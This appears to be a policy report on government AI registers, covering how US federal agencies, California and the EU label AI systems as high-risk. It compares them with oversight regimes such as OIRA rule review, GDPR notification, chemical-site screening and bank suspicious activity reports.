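| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Priority for education, and how closely to supervise parole |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | How to respond to parole violations, and when to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Whether a student cheated in an exam |
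| Turnitin AI detection | California State University | Whether a student used AI to write an essay |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Whether to ask a claimant for more information |

The corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, so the first survey should have included it. KPBS reports that the technology department attributes the better result to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, including by meeting with them.

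That can only be part of the explanation. The technology department says it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. It asked whether the automated features were switched on, whether they materially affected real people, and whether staff acted on the output immediately or used it in a longer review. These questions are a good way to remove systems that don't belong on the list, but they can't uncover a system that an agency never mentioned. The department doesn't describe similar interviews with the 165 agencies that reported nothing.

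Two other changes seem more likely to have revealed the missing systems. One is embarrassment, since journalists had named two of the agencies whose answer of "none" was wrong or doubtful. The other is that, according to the technology department, agencies checked their own inventories of systems against the definition. If those checks turned up the missing systems, California's narrow list improved because agencies started from a broader one.

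The interviews were still useful. Six agencies withdrew seven of the 15 reported systems, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal. Most of the withdrawals look correct, including those of two tools for general traffic research, a cybersecurity product, a funding portal that doesn't use AI, and a science museum's system whose automated features were switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The agency says the system only compiles data, which the law exempts, but an outsider can't check that from the name and a short explanation.

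A supporter of narrow registers could reasonably point to how much detail California gives about each system. The state discloses, for example, that a prisoner with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment can't join its community re-entry programmes. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so the prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The federal inventory's multiple-choice answers are unlikely to include anything this specific.

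However, the agencies wrote these descriptions themselves, and the entry for the fraud software doesn't mention the 600,000 legitimate claims. A state could also ask for the same detail about high-risk systems and only a few lines about the rest, so the detail isn't a strong reason to leave the rest out.

California's inventory law doesn't cover the courts, the University of California or local governments, though local police forces are among the most likely users of risky AI. KPBS notes that the inventory also omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and California State University's contract for ChatGPT. Both may well be low-risk in most uses, but the public has no entry to question if staff start using them for something more serious. In 2023 Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI. The technology department refused to give it to CalMatters, saying that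 doing so would create an unnecessary security risk.

### Who decides what is high-impact in the federal inventory

Federal agencies also classify their own AI, but a use that an agency judges not to be high-impact stays on the list and is exempt only from the seven minimum practices. If the use belongs to one of the 15 presumed high-impact categories, the agency marks it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so readers can see that the agency decided against the presumption.

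The 2025 inventory has 110 such entries. Homeland Security listed 46 among its active uses, nearly as many as the 51 it labelled high-impact. Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 13. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies had given the same reason, that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the test "extremely narrow".

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thinks the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That would be easier, but it would also bring in many more systems, each needing a full review. Reviewing just the 110 disputed entries would take 4,400 hours at the 40 hours each assumed earlier. Screening the whole federal inventory at an hour per entry would take less time, so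 an overly broad high-risk label could dilute scrutiny faster than an overly long list.

The dispute predates the current rules. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* explained in early 2025 that the Biden-era definition of a "rights-impacting" use also referred to "a principal basis". The article argues that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, and that Homeland Security was reading the phrase too narrowly. The department had first presumed that all its immigration AI affected people's rights, then dropped that presumption for many uses once it applied the test.

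One system the department judged not to affect rights was a border surveillance tool that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. The department reasoned that an agent checks the output before acting. Just Security replied that the tool's whole purpose is to start a process that ends with finding and detaining people. That is a good objection to this decision, but the article also claims that nearly everything about these operations affects rights. If the department accepted that and labelled everything, the label would be no more useful to a reviewer than reports from a bank that reports every transaction.

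### Which downgrades look correct

Brookings matched 207 entries that had a risk label in 2024 to entries in 2025. Agencies had kept the label on 175 and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One of the 32 is a tool that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies again cited the principal basis test. Agencies also added the label to eight existing entries, including uses in health care billing and diagnosis.

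Brookings matched entries by agency and name, so it would have missed any tool that an agency had renamed. HHS may have such a tool, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out*. In 2024, HHS listed AI that recommended how staff should prioritize reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care. The 2025 list has a very similar entry under a new name, but it mentions only extracting details from the reports and checking that they are complete. The lower label makes sense if HHS removed the ranking function, but if it changed only the description, a tool that affects which child's report has to wait would no longer be required to have the safeguards. HHS didn't respond to FedScoop's questions.

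Another HHS tool, built with Palantir, extracts information about parents from notices about children whom border officials have separated from their families. HHS labelled it "safety-impacting" in 2024 but now says that it only extracts key data and isn't a principal basis for decisions. The downgrade may be correct, because staff used to record the information manually and inconsistently, so the tool could easily have reduced mistakes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that there is very little room for error in cases involving separated children. He also complained that the department's two-sentence justification was too short to show whether it had read the rules faithfully or opportunistically.

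HHS has a weaker case for its label on a planned tool that would read scholarship essays from future health workers and "do the first cut at scoring". The department didn't even mark it as presumed high-impact. But a low first score could keep an essay from being read properly, and the scholarship affects a person's access to education. The tool isn't in use yet, so HHS can still change the label.

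Homeland Security's most disputed determination concerns ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. According to FedScoop, the department says ELITE isn't high-impact because its output is "limited to normalized address data". A wrong address could send officers to the wrong home when they are looking for someone to arrest, though extracting an address from a loan application is harmless. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the department's classifications "jarring to see".

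We can't tell from this what share of the 110 determinations are wrong, because critics have picked the ones that look worst and no auditor appears to have checked a random sample. But critics could pick them only because the entries were still on the list. To its credit, California also published the seven systems agencies withdrew, along with their reasons for withdrawing them, although it can't do the same for systems agencies never reported.

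### Changes around the safeguards deadline

Several agencies changed a label or status at about the time the safeguards became compulsory in April 2026. The Department of Energy had two high-impact uses in operation, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. FedScoop reported that the department relabelled both as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the safeguards to either. The new label is probably right, since staff mostly use these general office tools for routine work. But the timing raises the suspicion that the department made the change to avoid the safeguards, and it didn't respond to a request for comment.

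The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which followed the rules if the department really stopped using them.

More worryingly, the July 2026 inventory lists ICE's tool for capturing and analysing licence plates as a pilot, which can be exempt from the safeguards, even though the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted its answers about the safeguards, all of which had said "in progress". The change would be legitimate if ICE had cut its use of the tool to a small, short trial, but the entry doesn't show whether it did.

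The same update downgraded a Customs and Border Protection app that lets travellers verify their identity. The agency gave no justification and removed safeguard information it had already published. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop this might be the most troubling entry because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

Homeland Security did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. The department described the database as an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. But the database uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and a false match could presumably count heavily against an applicant.

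The department also moved one use in the other direction, to high-impact, and added information about its safeguards. This was "Answer Engine", a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. Bowman took the change as a sign that reclassification can work. He was less happy with the department's answer that an appeal process was "not applicable", because he thinks the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

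Bowman wants a written justification for every downgrade. This would take little extra work, because the department should already have written one for uses presumed to be high-impact and would only have to publish it, leaving out anything the law protects.

### AI in federal hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies they were applying the high-impact label too often. Its director, Kupor (2026), gave the most detailed official reading so far of "principal basis" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In his view, AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. He says the test is "functional, not formal", so a human signature alone isn't enough.

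Kupor applies this to common uses of AI in hiring:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | An official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
| Checking CVs against minimum qualifications | An official reads the underlying documents and bases the decision on them | Officials approve the AI's output without independent review |
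| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the score, or the AI is the only scorer and officials can't review its basis |

Kupor also considers AI that only analyses past hiring in aggregate to be generally not high-impact. These are OPM's views rather than official OMB determinations, and each agency must still decide about its own system. He supplies model wording for the decision, with one box to tick for high-impact and one for not high-impact.

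OPM argues that too much caution is also harmful. Its chief information officer, Starr, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring takes 87 days on average. An employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other people benefit from faster hiring, so many employees do nothing. Starr says agencies often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An agency that already depends on a tool has an incentive to avoid that label, as discussed earlier, but one still deciding whether to adopt a tool may assume the label applies and give up.

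In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but was concerned about AI that evaluates applicants. He said summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the decision. He and Kupor agree that the high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool, and Anex-Ries added that it only requires sensible safeguards.

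Kupor's distinction makes sense, but it depends on officials reading every application in full even when they are busy, in which case the AI saves less time than OPM hopes. If they start to skim, the tool becomes high-impact by Kupor's own test, even though the software and its inventory entry have not changed. The patent examiners discussed earlier checked applications less thoroughly when they had less time, and personnel officers could easily do the same.

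An agency would therefore have to keep checking how its officials use the tool. Kupor asks for some of this, including sample accuracy checks and a new determination if an audit finds that the human review isn't working. So an agency can honestly justify the lower-risk label only by doing a fair amount of the monitoring that the higher-risk one would require.

ICE labelled its CV-screening tool high-impact in January. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates, and ICE had retired it by July. Under Kupor's reading, an agency with a similar tool could now choose the lower label if officials could trace and check each score.

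### The European Union's dispute over exempted systems

The EU has a compromise between a narrow register and a broad one. Its AI Act lists high-risk areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and companies that supply AI for them must normally meet strict requirements. But a supplier can exempt its own system if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, which the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) summarises:

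- It performs only a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A supplier that uses it must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU's database. The database therefore leaves out email sorters and most other everyday AI, but includes systems in sensitive areas that their suppliers consider harmless. These systems are roughly the EU's equivalent of the 110 disputed federal entries.

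The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed dropping registration for these exempted systems. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on suppliers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks, and said its changes wouldn't lower the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights. It estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million for the whole proposal, which also included longer deadlines and easier rules for mid-sized companies, so we can't tell from the estimate whether registration is expensive.

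The Commission didn't prepare a formal impact assessment either, because it considered the amendments technical and saw no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. For registration, at least, an obvious alternative was to keep the duty and shorten the form.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose that alternative. According to Paul, Weiss, they did so after objections from the EU's data protection bodies. The EU law published on 24 July 2026 keeps registration because it is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But lawmakers accepted part of the Commission's argument and simplified what suppliers must enter, to make the duty more proportionate. The law's explanation of the change includes no estimate of what registration costs or how much harm it prevents.

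Suppliers must still document why a system is exempt before they put it on the market, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes, and national authorities can ask to see their reasons. The best argument for keeping the register is that an authority can't ask a supplier to justify an exemption if it doesn't know the system exists. The short entry tells the authority whom to ask, and the supplier can keep the longer document until the authority requests it.

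The Commission's point about burden is stronger if nobody reads the entries. Its proposal estimated that its AI Office would need 53 staff, 15 of them from existing teams, for new duties supervising certain AI systems and running a test environment for companies, not for checking entries. National authorities will have to find the time to check exemptions themselves. There is little evidence yet of whether they will, because the EU has postponed the main requirements for these high-risk areas until December 2027.

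The Commission has also published draft guidelines that would make the exemption hard to use for AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. Paul, Weiss explains that a supplier would have to assess the agent as a whole, even if some of its steps would qualify separately. An agent that files applications, summarises CVs and recommends whom to interview would not be exempt just because filing is a narrow task. Kupor, by contrast, assesses common hiring uses one at a time, so a US agency could give each step the lower label without considering how much the steps together influence who gets hired.

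## How have other regulators found the few dangerous cases in a large intake?

Regulators in other fields have mostly asked many organisations for a little information and then looked closely at a few. The EU's data protection authorities and the White House office that reviews regulations have tried narrowing their intake, while the US chemical security programme and the agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions kept theirs broad. Only the White House office offers decent evidence that a smaller intake helped. Even there, the big cut was in the number of full reviews, because most agencies still had to list their minor rules.

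### The White House's review of regulations

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of OMB, which also collects the federal AI inventories. In 1981 President Reagan ordered most agencies to send their draft rules to OMB before publishing them. OIRA reviewed nearly 2,800 rules that year, on top of nearly 5,000 reviews of government paperwork, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. GAO concluded in 1983 that the extra work had made OIRA worse at its paperwork duties, and suggested that Congress consider barring the office from reviewing rules.

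This is a fairly clear case of new work weakening an office's existing work. But the new work was reviewing whole draft rules, which take OIRA far longer to read than entries on a list.

OIRA was already giving major rules more time in the 1980s. GAO's *Regulatory Review* (1989) counted 1,044 reviews in the first months of 1989, of which 1,005 concerned "nonmajor" rules, broadly those with an economic effect below $100 million a year. Reviews of nonmajor rules took about 27 days on average, while the average for final major rules had risen from 30 days in 1986 to 60 in 1989. OIRA therefore spent longer on major rules even though 96% of its reviews were of nonmajor ones. These figures don't show how many hours of work a review took, though, because a rule can wait for days without anyone working on it.

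In September 1993 President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which limited reviews to "significant" rules. A rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million a year, or materially harm things such as jobs, health or the environment
- conflict with another agency's work
- materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, fees or loans
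- raise new legal or policy questions

Agencies send OIRA a list of planned rules, each labeled significant or not. OIRA then has ten working days to overrule a label. It also exempted 31 small agencies and 35 categories of rule from review, and added more exemptions within months.

OIRA received an average of 192 rules a month from 1989 to 1992, but well under 100 a month in early 1994, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Executive Order No. 12866, Regulatory Planning and Review* (1994). The yearly number of reviews settled between 500 and 700, down from 2,000 to 3,000 under the Reagan order.

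The lists also show how well agencies classified their own rules. In the first six months, agencies listed 1,624 rules, of which 577 were significant. Agencies had labelled 316 of those correctly, and OIRA added the label to the other 261. Relying on the agencies alone would have missed 45% of the significant rules, so the earlier capacity example's assumption that owners would miss 40% of high-risk systems was not unreasonable.

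However, the 45% probably overstates how much agencies were hiding. Some had not given OIRA enough information to agree that a rule was minor, and disagreements became rarer as agencies gained experience. The Office of Management and Budget admitted that reviewers prefer to see more rules, just as rule writers prefer to avoid extra review. If OIRA applied the label too broadly, agencies missed fewer important rules than the figure suggests.

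Some agencies knew that most of their rules were not significant but kept sending OIRA all of them for months because they found that easier than deciding which ones were.

### Did a smaller intake make the reviews deeper?

The share of reviewed rules that changed during review rose from 16% in 1981 to 1989 to 37% in 1994 and 79% in 2010. The number of changed rules is more informative, because the share would have risen even if OIRA had only stopped reviewing rules it used to approve unchanged. About 390 rules a year changed in the 1980s. If OIRA reviewed between 500 and 700 rules in each of the later years, 190 to 260 changed in 1994 and 390 to 550 in 2010.

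At first, fewer rules changed than before, perhaps because the Clinton administration deliberately took a gentler approach to agencies. By 2010, at least as many rules were changing as in the 1980s, although the intake was only about a quarter as large.

These counts include spelling corrections and changes that agencies made on their own. When GAO checked files at two departments in 1996, it couldn't tell in about a third of cases whether OIRA had recommended any change. GAO's more informative *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003) examined 85 rules from health, safety and environmental agencies that had been changed, withdrawn or returned, and found that OIRA had significantly affected at least 25. For 20 of the others, OIRA had suggested only small edits or none. There is no comparable study from before 1993.

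OIRA's significant suggestions mostly reduced the burden on businesses and sometimes also reduced the expected benefits, so more changes don't necessarily mean more protection. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency removed manganese from a list of hazardous wastes at OIRA's recommendation.

Reviews eventually got longer. They averaged 26 days in the first six months of the new system, but OMB expected this to rise once the easy rules had gone. *A note on rule reviews*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, puts the usual time at just over two months, longer than in the early 1990s. OIRA completed 575 reviews in 2023.

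The staffing figures are the best reason to think the narrower intake helped. OIRA's staff ceiling fell from 90 in 1981 to 47 in 1997, but the number of rules per post also fell, from about 31 to between 11 and 15. With the old intake, the smaller office would have had around 50 rules per post and could hardly have reviewed them as carefully, especially since Congress gave it several new duties in the 1990s.

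The drawback was that OIRA stopped checking nearly two thirds of the rules on the lists. OMB said it didn't know whether agencies were giving those rules the care they deserved, and that it had "no independent basis for confirming or denying" agencies' assurances.

OIRA is a good model for sorting AI registers, since both depend on agencies to describe and label their own work. It is a worse guide to finding unlisted systems. An agency normally has to publish a rule for it to take effect, so it can't easily hide one for long, but it can use an AI tool for years without telling anyone outside.

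### The end of general notification in EU data protection

Under a 1995 EU directive, organisations generally had to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. Authorities kept public registers of these notifications and were supposed to check especially risky processing before it began. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, abolished the general duty to notify.

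GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* reproduces the part of the regulation's introduction where lawmakers explained why they ended the general notification duty. Notification created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". Lawmakers called the duty "indiscriminate" and wanted procedures focused on processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, such as some uses of new technology.

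Lawmakers said in the recital only that notification was costly and sometimes useless, although notification is often the first example that comes to mind against broad registration. They did not say that authorities had overlooked dangerous processing because they were busy with harmless notifications, which is what dilution would require. The recital also has no figures for how many notifications authorities received, how many they examined or what they found.

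Organisations now generally keep an internal record of their processing and show it to the authority on request. They must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that they can't reduce sufficiently, they must consult the authority before going ahead. Each authority also publishes a list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment, so organisations don't have to rely only on a general definition.

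The authority's intake therefore shrank from most computer processing to only the cases that organisations consider too risky to handle alone. The share that gets a full review may well be much higher than before, but there are no counts from either period to measure the change.

The new system has the same weakness as California's first AI survey. A company that wrongly decides its processing is low-risk never contacts the authority. Its internal record may describe the processing accurately, but the authority won't ask for the record unless it suspects something. Complaints and compulsory reports of data breaches can raise that suspicion, though often only after somebody has been harmed.

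The GDPR dropped the general duty to notify regulators of data processing, but in July 2026 EU lawmakers kept registration for AI systems that suppliers exempt from the high-risk rules. A difference in scope helps reconcile the two decisions. Nearly every employer, shop and school processes personal data, so a general duty to notify produces a huge number of entries about payrolls and customer lists. The AI database covers only systems in areas that lawmakers have already marked as sensitive. The GDPR is therefore a good precedent for not requiring a separate entry for every office chatbot, but a much weaker one for removing disputed systems from a register.

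### Chemical plants that terrorists might attack

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started a programme to protect chemical sites from terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* describes the programme's stages. Any site with more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to complete a questionnaire called the Top-Screen, which DHS used to pick out the sites that looked high-risk. Those sites then had to assess their vulnerabilities, which helped DHS confirm the ranking. They also had to write a security plan for DHS to review.

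GAO reported that by 2015 DHS had collected data from about 37,000 sites and ranked about 2,900 of them as high-risk. That is 8%, somewhat below the 12% of federal AI use cases that agencies label high-impact. DHS had no security plans to review for the other 34,000 or so sites.

The long delays came after DHS had sorted the sites by risk. In April 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need seven to nine years to clear its backlog of security plans. By July 2015 the estimate was nine to 12 months for the remaining 900 or so plans. GAO counted about 3,500 sites in the high-risk tiers in 2013. If most of them had plans in the backlog, the estimates imply that DHS went from clearing 400–500 plans a year to clearing 900–1,200.

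DHS therefore at least doubled its pace, though its list was not much shorter. It had identified about 40,000 sites at the start and still had data from 37,000 in 2015. This is strong evidence that the broad intake didn't cause the delay in reviews. A smaller intake might have freed a few of the staff who processed questionnaires, but it would not have removed any plans from the backlog.

The rule for sorting sites into tiers was a more lasting problem. In 2013, GAO found that DHS had not fully assessed the rule and recommended that DHS account for every element of risk. DHS revised the rule to cover threat, vulnerability and consequences, and introduced the new version in October 2016. In 2018, GAO reported that DHS was collecting new or updated data from about 27,000 sites to rank them again.

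For about nine years, DHS used a ranking method it later had to replace. Reviewing plans faster during that time would have helped less than it seemed, because some of the plans may have come from the wrong sites. But DHS had a broad list, so it knew whom to ask when it changed the rule. If it had listed only the 2,900 sites it had already judged high-risk, it would have had to find the others again.

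The ranking also depended on what owners reported. According to The Washington Times (2015), the owner of one site with more than 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas, reported a "distance of concern" (roughly how far a release could endanger people) of 0.9 miles. GAO's investigators thought it was at least 2.4 miles. A circle with a 2.4-mile radius covers about seven times the area, so the mistake could make a plant near a town look much less dangerous. GAO concluded that DHS had no reasonable assurance that it had identified all the highest-risk sites.

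GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that DHS later added checks on owners' data and had begun working with other agencies to find sites that should have completed the questionnaire but might not have. A legal duty to register did not by itself produce a complete list, as the Small Business Administration's AI inventory also shows.

There is little evidence on whether the programme made an attack less likely to succeed. In 2018 GAO was still telling DHS to measure how far it had reduced sites' vulnerability. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the cybersecurity guidance for roughly 3,300 high-risk sites was more than ten years old. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so DHS lost its power to make sites report or to enforce their plans.

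Like a broad AI register, the programme covered many cases of which few were high-risk, but it had two advantages. Owners had to report when they held a certain quantity of a listed chemical, which an inspector can measure. DHS also decided which sites were high-risk, whereas federal agencies label their own AI.

### Banks' reports of suspicious activity

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

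Financial firms must also report cash transactions above $10,000 even when nothing looks wrong, and they filed 21.5 million of these reports. These are therefore more like ordinary entries on an AI register, while the suspicious activity reports are more like high-impact labels.

The reports go into a database that investigators search, so nobody has to read all 26 million. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in 2025, about 61.4 million of them from federal agencies that hold the data in their own systems. An investigator typically starts by searching for a name, and sees harmless reports only if they mention it.

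A suspicious activity report that nobody reads this year may still help an investigator who searches for the same company in three years' time. Sources told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that nobody reads most of these reports. That common complaint is probably true, but it is less damning than it sounds if the reports can be useful later.

Nobody knows what share of the reports are useful. Law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of users who searched the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that 2% to 10% of recipients answered earlier surveys.

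FBI figures give a rough idea of the share of suspicious activity reports that are useful. People the FBI was investigating in five major crime programmes appeared in about 20,000 of the reports filed in 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the database and some reports will matter later. But a suspect's name can also appear in a report that contains nothing new to the FBI.

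In 2025, 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, began with a report in the database. By the agency's breakdown, about 10% of all new investigations began with a suspicious activity report and 1% with a cash report. Firms file more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports, so a suspicious activity report was about 40 times as likely to start an investigation.

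Yet the main subject of two thirds of the new investigations also appeared in a cash report. That doesn't prove the cash reports helped, since anyone who runs a cash business will appear in many of them. Still, it suggests that routine entries on an AI register can help people who already suspect a dangerous system, though they will rarely alert anyone to one. For example, the federal inventory settled whose technology Mobile Fortify used.

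### Do banks file too many reports?

Banks can face large fines for failing to report a crime, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. In Takáts's model, a bank that fears such fines enough reports everything. The industry term for a milder version is "defensive filing", in which a bank reports a transaction mainly to protect itself.

It is hard to measure how common defensive reports are, because they look much like other cautious ones. Bankers have long doubted whether filing is worthwhile, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) mentions their concerns about its cost and about how much anybody used the reports. The recent growth in filings, about 12% in three years, is too small to show that banks are panicking and could easily reflect more fraud or more payments.

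For its 2024 audit, GAO held seven group interviews with 46 people from banks, casinos and other financial firms. They said that without more specific guidance, their monitoring software could raise too many false alarms, taking staff time away from more productive work. Such false alarms dilute scrutiny at the organisation that files the reports, and an AI register could have the same effect on an office that has to fill in hundreds of forms. The interviewees had an obvious interest in lighter rules, and GAO did not choose them to represent the whole industry.

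In all seven interviews, people asked for more feedback on which reports had helped. The lack of it is a serious flaw, since a bank that never learns which reports were useful can't get better at choosing what to report. Giving feedback need not take much work. Ten firms filed about 48% of the suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), so regular meetings with their compliance departments would cover almost half of the intake.

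Doubling the reporting thresholds for both cash and suspicious activity would have reduced cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to FinCEN analysis cited by GAO. In a later study of cash reports, GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number that go unused without making the reports less useful to investigators. GAO said this would mean less work for the firms that file them, but didn't argue that investigators would catch more criminals with fewer reports to search.

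Recent reforms have mostly tried to reduce the burden on banks, but in July 2025 Congress enlarged the intake by extending anti-money-laundering duties to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Investment advisers won't have to file suspicious activity reports until 2028, as FinCEN (2026) notes in its proposal to reform the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes.

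That proposal, from April 2026, could reduce defensive filing more than changing the threshold would. It accepts that a bank can't detect and report every illicit transaction, and it would make it harder to punish a bank for small failures in carrying out its programme, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. If banks file defensively because they fear fines, they should file fewer pointless reports under such a rule. However, the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves.

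In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to make firms keep records of some cross-border transfers as small as $250, leaving the threshold at $3,000 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). FinCEN also proposed writing into its rules an existing exemption that spares banks from checking who owns a corporate customer each time it opens another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). The closest equivalent for AI registers would be to let agencies carry over unchanged entries from the previous year.

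### Where the bottleneck was

| Case | Intake | Who decides what looks high-risk | Share sent to full review | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA before 1993 | 2,000 to 3,000 draft rules a year | OIRA, after receiving the draft | Nearly all got some review | Intake |
| OIRA after 1993 | 1,624 listed rules in six months | The agency, but OIRA can overrule it | 36% | Staff |
| EU data protection before the GDPR | Most computer processing of personal data | The authority | Unknown | Possibly intake |
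| EU data protection under the GDPR | Cases where a high risk remains | The organisation | Unknown | Sorting by owners |
| Chemical sites | About 37,000 questionnaires | DHS | 8% | Full review, then the sorting rule |
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.8 million a year | The bank, then investigators | Unknown | Poor feedback, and probably investigators' time |

The intake was clearly a bottleneck only at OIRA before 1993, when the office reviewed nearly every draft rule. Cutting the intake there meant fewer reviews. An ordinary entry on the federal AI inventory doesn't trigger a review, so removing it would save much less time. NASA came closer to OIRA's old system when it completed an impact assessment for every AI use case.

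A long list did little harm when reviewers could ignore most of it. DHS didn't need security plans from the 34,000 lower-risk chemical sites, and an investigator searching for a name doesn't need to read millions of other reports. But DHS and investigators both relied on information from owners or banks, and a mistake such as the ammonia plant's could cause them to miss a dangerous case. An overseer that stops reading most entries should use some of the time it saves to check a sample of them.

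The more important difference between the cases is who can correct a wrong label. DHS ranked the chemical sites itself, and OIRA could overrule an agency within ten working days. Under the GDPR, an authority usually doesn't hear about processing whose risk its owner has misjudged. The federal AI inventory falls in between, because OMB sees the lower-risk entries but doesn't have to check their labels.

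OMB could probably manage such a check. OIRA went through 1,624 labels in six months, and most agencies didn't have their lists ready until the second half of that period. The 2025 AI inventory had 3,611 entries for the whole year. AI labels may take longer to check, though, because a draft rule's text usually shows what it will do, while the "principal basis" test depends on how officials use a system's output.

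## Would these registers show which systems have dangerous capabilities?

These registers mostly wouldn't show which systems have dangerous capabilities. In the federal inventory, the high-impact label depends on how a decision affects people, not on what the underlying model can do. Even if OMB checked every label and found them all correct, a reader couldn't tell which of the 3,611 entries run on a model that can carry out a cyberattack. California's inventory and the EU's database of high-risk systems also sort AI by how people use it.

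This makes sense for a register meant to protect people from bad decisions. A simple scoring formula such as ICE's Hurricane Score deserves the high-impact label, and a chatbot that tidies letters doesn't, even if its underlying model could also break into a company's network.

### What the form leaves out

To judge whether a system could cause large-scale harm, a reviewer would want to know at least four things. OMB's 2025 form has no field for any of them, though some fields come close:

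| What a reviewer would want to know | Closest field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version the system runs on | The vendor's name and a broad class of AI | The model's name, unless the agency volunteers it |
| What tests of the model's dangerous capabilities found | Whether the agency did pre-deployment testing | The results, and any answer at all for most entries |
| Which tools, accounts and data the system can use | Whether the system has a security authorisation, and under what name | The permissions themselves |
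| How much it does without a person's approval | A description of its outputs, and whether it has a fail-safe | Which actions need approval |

Agencies have to answer the questions about testing and fail-safes only for deployed high-impact uses, not for an ordinary chatbot. Even an agency that does answer them could truthfully report that it had tested a tool after checking only that the tool's summaries were accurate.

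Leaving out a system's permissions matters as much as leaving out its model. Two offices could each list a coding assistant from the same vendor. One assistant might suggest a few lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject, while the other can log in to live servers and run commands overnight. The second is far more dangerous if the model makes a mistake or somebody hijacks it, but the two entries could be identical unless an official mentioned the difference in a free-text field.

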